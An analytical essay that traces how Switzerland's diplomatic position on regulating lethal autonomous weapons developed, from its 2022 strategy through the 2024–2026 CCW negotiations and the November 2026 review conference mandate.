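- The 23 states would work to prohibit autonomous weapons that are not predictable or controllable enough to meet legal requirements, and would do so in a way that addresses ethical imperatives.
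- For other autonomous weapons they would seek limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. They would also seek requirements for human control that allow people to intervene in time and switch the weapon off.
- National weapons reviews are worth strengthening, but they are "not sufficient to deal with all issues" that autonomous weapons raise.
- Voluntary measures, such as sharing national policies and good practice, can build confidence. They are "not a replacement for" international rules.

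Several of these points go beyond earlier Swiss statements. The December statement demanded only that states prevent the use of unlawful weapons, while the March paper also covers their development. Covering development matters because a state that is allowed to develop a weapon has time to acquire an interest in keeping it.

Switzerland conceded more on weapons reviews. It had earlier defended national reviews against critics who objected that reviewers had no common standard. The 2022 paper still gives reviews an "important complementary role", but it also calls for international limits that would provide such a standard.

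The 2022 paper also omits the cautious "today" of the 2016 paper. It states that weapons that select and engage targets without any human control "would not only be unlawful" but also ethically questionable, particularly with regard to human dignity. The Federal Council had used almost the same sentence in its strategy a month earlier.

However, the words "legally binding" do not appear in the paper. The 23 states wrote of "rules", "limits" and "regulations", and promised to work together to "prohibit" certain weapons. The strongest sign that they wanted binding rules is the point about voluntary measures, which rules out relying on good practice alone. But its examples are national policies and guidance, and a government could still argue that a joint political declaration is more than these. A prohibition in the ordinary legal sense would need a treaty or protocol, so the paper makes more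 sense as a step toward binding rules, although the states did not say so outright.

### Why the position moved

Swiss officials gave several reasons for wanting international rules. In December 2021 they and their partners warned that technology could advance faster than the talks, and said that states had an interest in showing that the CCW could produce results. The 2022 strategy adds the risks that some actors will misuse autonomous weapons outside existing norms, that an arms race will develop, and that crises will escalate faster.

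The government also wrote that the Swiss army has "a fundamental interest in international rules". The army has no use for weapons outside human control, but it sees advantages in some autonomous functions, such as defending against missiles that approach too fast for a human to react. It therefore wanted rules that take account of both military and humanitarian needs. This helps explain why Switzerland combined prohibitions with regulation instead of seeking a complete ban.

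None of these reasons explains why Switzerland stopped calling a political declaration the most promising way forward. The Federal Council does not mention its 2019 preference in the strategy's pages on autonomous weapons, and the December statement and March paper contain no explanation either. These documents also contain no reference to Swiss public opinion.

Outside observers have mostly tried to explain Switzerland's opposition to a complete ban. Stephen Herzog of the Center for Security Studies told Swissinfo that the reasons were economic and diplomatic, and that Switzerland, a leading country in robotics and AI, feared for its exports. Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs thought this fear only partly justified, because the talks were mainly about the use of weapons, not export controls, but accepted that a ban could discourage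 investment in research. The government said in 2017 that it opposed a ban because it might outlaw useful systems, including some that could help to spare civilians. Herzog inferred the export motive, though it is compatible with the government's explanation.

The timing does fit a wider change in the talks. In *CCW Group of Governmental Experts August 2021 meeting analysis*, Moyes (2021) wrote that the international conversation "has been transformed in 2021" and had settled on a combination of prohibitions and regulations. Moyes wrote for Article 36, an advocacy group that had long promoted that combination, and did not claim that the change had influenced Switzerland.

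In 2022, the Swiss foreign ministry told Swissinfo that IHL applies to all weapons, including autonomous ones, "so there is no vacuum". Laura Bruun of SIPRI disagreed, telling Swissinfo that the lack of explicit rules creates a vacuum "depending on how the law is interpreted". The government conceded in the strategy that states had yet to agree on the right balance between a weapon's autonomy and the timing and quality of human control.

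## Two tiers of rules and the negotiations of 2024 to 2026

In December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/241, which asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons. Switzerland, a lead sponsor of the resolution, set out its version of the two-tier approach in its reply, dated 24 May 2024.

### Which weapons to prohibit

The definition in the Swiss reply covers weapons that, once activated, can identify a target, select it and apply force to it "without direct human intervention". This is narrower than the 2017 definition, under which autonomy was a matter of degree. Software that proposes targets to an officer, who then decides whether to fire, could count as partly autonomous under the 2017 definition but falls outside the 2024 one. Switzerland treats such software as part of the wider issue of military AI.

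Switzerland also stopped separating "fully" from "partially" autonomous weapons, as the Federal Council had done in 2022. What matters in the 2024 reply is whether an army could use the weapon lawfully. The first tier would rule out:

- weapons that are not reliable or predictable enough to carry out the intent of an operator or commander, or that could function outside their defined parameters;
- weapons whose effects nobody can limit as IHL requires, for example because nobody can sufficiently restrict the extent and timing of the force they use;
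- weapons that an army cannot otherwise use in accordance with international law, in particular IHL and human rights law.

The list closely follows the 2022 strategy. The mention of human rights law matters mostly outside armed conflict, because police may kill only under much stricter conditions than soldiers in battle.

The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs lists four prohibitions on its website. Three roughly match the classes above, and the fourth covers weapons whose repercussions nobody can attribute to a responsible commander. Because the fourth concerns the chain of command rather than the weapon's behaviour, it could rule out even an accurate and predictable weapon, for example if several units shared control of a networked swarm and nobody could tell whose decision had led to a strike. In the 2024 reply, Switzerland pursues the same aim through human control instead of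 a separate prohibition. The web page is undated, so it is unclear whether the ministry added the fourth prohibition after the reply or had dropped it by then. Either way, the prohibition would close only part of the responsibility gap, because a commander who must answer for a strike may still be guilty of no crime.

The wording on timing is the most useful addition in the case of the munition that circles for two hours, since reviewers could find that nobody can sufficiently restrict when it strikes near a road with civilian traffic. The ministry's fourth test would change little, because one identifiable commander activated the munition and set its limits.

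The May list does not prohibit weapons simply for lacking human control, but Switzerland proposed such a prohibition three months later at the GGE. In *Remarks by the Swiss delegation*, disarmament ambassador Julien Thöni (2024) called it "the most central point" that states should prohibit autonomous weapons if they work without human judgement or "appropriate control", or if their effects are not sufficiently predictable, reliable, traceable or explainable. He also proposed prohibiting systems that can set their own objectives, or change their programme or mission without human validation. In 2020 Switzerland had only expressed concern about weapons that "evolve". The word "appropriate" leaves the necessary amount of control open, but the proposal would prohibit weapons under no human control.

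### Duties for the remaining weapons

For weapons that armies can in principle use lawfully, Switzerland proposed limits on their parameters and on where armies deploy them, along with "positive obligations to uphold human control". Unlike a prohibition, a positive obligation requires a state to act, for example by training the people who activate a weapon.

Switzerland holds that people can exercise control throughout a weapon's life cycle, notably in the targeting cycle. They can also "embed" some control in advance, for example when an engineer builds in a geographical limit. This position is compatible with the Dutch view that control during planning and activation may be enough, but it does not rule out Brazil's demand for control closer to the strike.

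The 2024 reply has no list of duties. A paper on military AI from 2025 gives a better idea of what they might be, since it counts autonomous weapons among the high-risk uses. In that paper, Switzerland wants states to:

- train systems on representative data;
- test them under realistic conditions;
- monitor their performance during use;
- validate and formally approve them again after modifications;
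- disable or archive them securely when they leave service.

The duty to approve modified systems addresses a weakness of the weapons review. If an army reviews a system in January and updates its software in June, the January result may no longer describe the weapon the troops are using.

The 2025 paper also warns that developers could build an overly permissive reading of the law into a system, for example by broadening the definition of a lawful target or accepting more harm to civilians. Software would repeat that reading in every attack, whereas an officer's lax reading affects only the attacks that officer plans. Switzerland concludes that states must safeguard the integrity of legal norms. The warning applies to the compliance-based approach itself and supports the critics who told Switzerland in 2016 that national reviewers needed a common standard.

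### "An instrument" without a legal form, 2024 and 2025

In the 2024 reply, Switzerland said it was "actively supporting the negotiation of an international instrument". It also "takes note" of the joint call by the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC for a legally binding instrument by 2026. In UN usage, "takes note" expresses neither approval nor disapproval.

Another passage leans further toward binding law. Switzerland used a phrase from the preamble of the CCW, seeing a need to continue "the codification and progressive development" of the international law that applies in armed conflict. States do not codify law in a political declaration. Still, Switzerland did not endorse the joint call, though it could have done so in a few words.

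In September 2025 Switzerland joined a statement that Brazil read out for 39 parties and three observer states. France, Germany, Italy and Pakistan also joined. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) describes the rolling text as a "sufficient basis for negotiations of an instrument", but does not specify whether the instrument should be binding. That November, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland put the statement forward as an official document, *Working paper* (2025), on behalf of 44 states.

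On 23 October 2025, the Swiss delegation addressed the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Its *Déclaration de la Suisse* (2025) supported launching negotiations once the GGE had completed its mandate and called the CCW the most suitable forum. It added that some of the challenges go beyond IHL and armed conflict. Switzerland and twenty other states also co-sponsored that autumn's draft resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025).

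In 2025 Switzerland became more definite about when to negotiate, but not about whether the result should be binding. It had a practical reason to avoid that question, since the GGE's mandate left the legal form open and neutral wording attracted more supporters. By September 2026, 76 states had backed negotiations on the basis of the text, 70 of them parties to the CCW, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots. Some of these states had never explicitly supported a legal instrument.

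### The text of September 2026

The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced the rolling text in 2024 as a synthesis of states' proposals. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) opens with the understanding that every passage is provisional until there is consensus on the whole text.

The text left its legal form open, but the question still affected its content in the last week of the mandate. On 3 September 2026, in den Bosch told delegates that he had removed a paragraph. Some states rejected its use of "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. The exchange appears in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session.

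The Swiss delegate replied that many elements of the draft fell short of Switzerland's ambitions but that it was a "minimum substantive basis" for moving forward. The delegate said any further deletion would jeopardize the whole package. Switzerland would judge the text by whether it preserved existing obligations under IHL, kept clear prohibitions alongside effective regulation, and was robust enough to support the next phase of work.

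The GGE adopted its report by consensus the next day, after more deletions. At a preparatory meeting for the review conference the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, also an automatic transcript. Cuba regretted the loss of the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, the same four properties that Thöni had wanted to build into a prohibition in 2024. Armenia had still welcomed the safeguards on reliability in the draft of 3 September, so they were apparently deleted in the final day and a half, after the Swiss warning.

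The surviving content is still considerable for a group that had struggled for years to agree on a definition. In den Bosch listed a characterisation of the weapons, a requirement of control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk at various stages of the weapons' life cycle, and measures on responsibility. According to *Killerroboter* (2026), a report in the Swiss weekly WOZ, the states agreed that the text concerns weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. This is very close to the Swiss definition of 2024.

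Delegations disagreed about the prohibitions. France said the report contained clear prohibitions and confirmed the two-tier approach. Brazil said the language on prohibitions was weaker than before, and that the text no longer recognised the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Both could be right if the report affirms IHL's prohibitions in general terms without specifying which autonomous weapons they cover. But the Swiss first tier was meant to specify those weapons, so on Brazil's account the text falls well short of the second Swiss test.

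Switzerland accepted the report, which any party could have blocked. At the preparatory meeting, its delegate called the outcome "a starting point" and regretted the loss of elements that Switzerland considered central. The delegate said these should remain under consideration in the next phase.

### A binding instrument as the stated objective

In the same speech, the Swiss delegate gave the clearest answer so far on legal form: "the objective remains a legally binding instrument within the CCW". Switzerland was also open to combining legally binding elements with "politically binding" ones, such as commitments in a political declaration, which create no legal obligation.

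The delegate didn't say which elements would be binding. In its 2022 strategy, the Federal Council was willing to accept non-binding principles for weapons that armies can use lawfully. This suggests that a protocol might contain the prohibitions, while a declaration might cover some of the rules on human control.

The word "remains" makes the objective sound older than the documents show. In 2022 the government named a new protocol as one example of regulation, and in 2024 and 2025 Switzerland referred to an instrument without specifying its form. Switzerland also did not say that it would reject a purely political result. By keeping the instrument within the CCW, it accepted that opponents of binding rules could veto them.

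It was firmer about procedure, calling it the "logical next step" to carry the agreed elements forward through negotiations and saying that extending the existing mandate or merely holding more discussions would not match the urgency of the issue. At the same meeting, Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. The United States asked for more time on how existing law applies, and for voluntary exchanges about national practice. Singapore warned that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities stayed outside it. Singapore's warning is the best argument for patience, but it also gives those states a reason to wait.

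### The review conference of November 2026

Thöni presided over the Seventh Review Conference, which ran from 16 November into the early hours of 21 November. A year earlier, the Eastern European states had given up their turn to nominate a president, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* (2025) suggested that few delegations wanted the job.

A president has to find a text that all 128 parties can accept, so Thöni's work on a compromise is poor evidence of what Switzerland wanted. Thöni had spoken for Switzerland in 2024, but at the conference Reto Wollenmann, the foreign ministry's senior adviser on AI and international security, sat with the national delegations.

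The conference began with strong support for negotiations. On 29 October, 163 countries had voted in the First Committee for a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Nine abstained, and the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). There were also two rival plans for a binding protocol, one from the seven states led by Brazil and Austria and the other from Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the committee responsible for autonomous weapons. Switzerland was not among the seven. This may have been due more to Thöni's coming presidency than to reluctance, since Switzerland had called for negotiations in September.

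At a reception on the first evening, Wollenmann showed a Peruvian colleague a paragraph on his phone. Under the proposal, states would take steps toward negotiations and decide later whether the agreement would be legally or politically binding. According to WOZ, Wollenmann then took the idea to the American and Russian representatives. From the next day, the talks on autonomous weapons took place in informal meetings closed to the public, because Russia wanted to change the rules of procedure to stop observers such as the EU from speaking.

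| | Task | Legal form | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states, October | Negotiate a draft protocol, over 25 days | Binding | 2027 |
| Schialer's draft, 23 October | Negotiate a draft protocol, over 30 days | Binding | 2028 |
| Wollenmann's suggestion, 16 November | Pave the way to negotiations | Decide later | None mentioned |
| Agreed mandate, 21 November | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus | Decide at the end | 2028 |

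The agreed mandate is much closer to Wollenmann's paragraph than to either plan for a protocol. The paragraph may not have been its source, since leaving the form open was an obvious compromise and the GGE had worked that way for three years. But the paragraph does show that on the first day a Swiss official was ready to postpone the question of binding rules, ten weeks after the Swiss delegation had named them as the objective.

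The trade is defensible. Without American and Russian consent there would have been no mandate, and a mandate without a fixed form at least keeps a protocol possible. Wollenmann also told WOZ that it was valuable in itself for the United States, China and Russia to be working together on IHL. The drawback is that states will draft for two years without knowing whether they are writing law. The argument over "shall" and "should" in September suggests how much trouble that can cause.

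### Who opposed a binding mandate, and the reactions

Reports of the opposition name different countries. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. A Swissinfo report excerpted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) names the United States among the opponents and says nearly 100 countries favoured negotiating a binding ban. The Swiss news agency's report in Blick, *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre sur les robots* (2026), names both Russia and the United States as opponents of a binding agreement. It also quotes Thöni, as president, explaining that some countries rejected the word "negotiate" but accepted "elaborate".

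Thöni told reporters that the coming talks would have to settle the two-tier question of which weapons states can prohibit under IHL and which they can only regulate. Switzerland had hoped to settle most of this question before the conference.

The foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward for humanitarian disarmament and a sign that progress was still possible despite geopolitical tensions. Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026) reported that the ministry also acknowledged that most of the work was still to come, and that a majority had wanted a mandate for a binding instrument but had failed to get it because the CCW decides by consensus.

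Campaigners were much less pleased. Stop Killer Robots said the "watered-down mandate" did not really open the way to a binding instrument, and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said it lacked the urgent steps the pace of the technology required. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, which advocates for international law, told the Associated Press that states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could be seen as half empty.

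The ministry has a point, because the new mandate is for an instrument, whereas the old one was only for elements of one. That is more than the "mere rollover" Switzerland had rejected in September. But Switzerland had also called for negotiations, and the parties struck out that word. The campaigners are right that the mandate commits no one to binding rules. When the two years end in 2028, the parties will again need consensus, and the United States or Russia can refuse a protocol, as they did in November.
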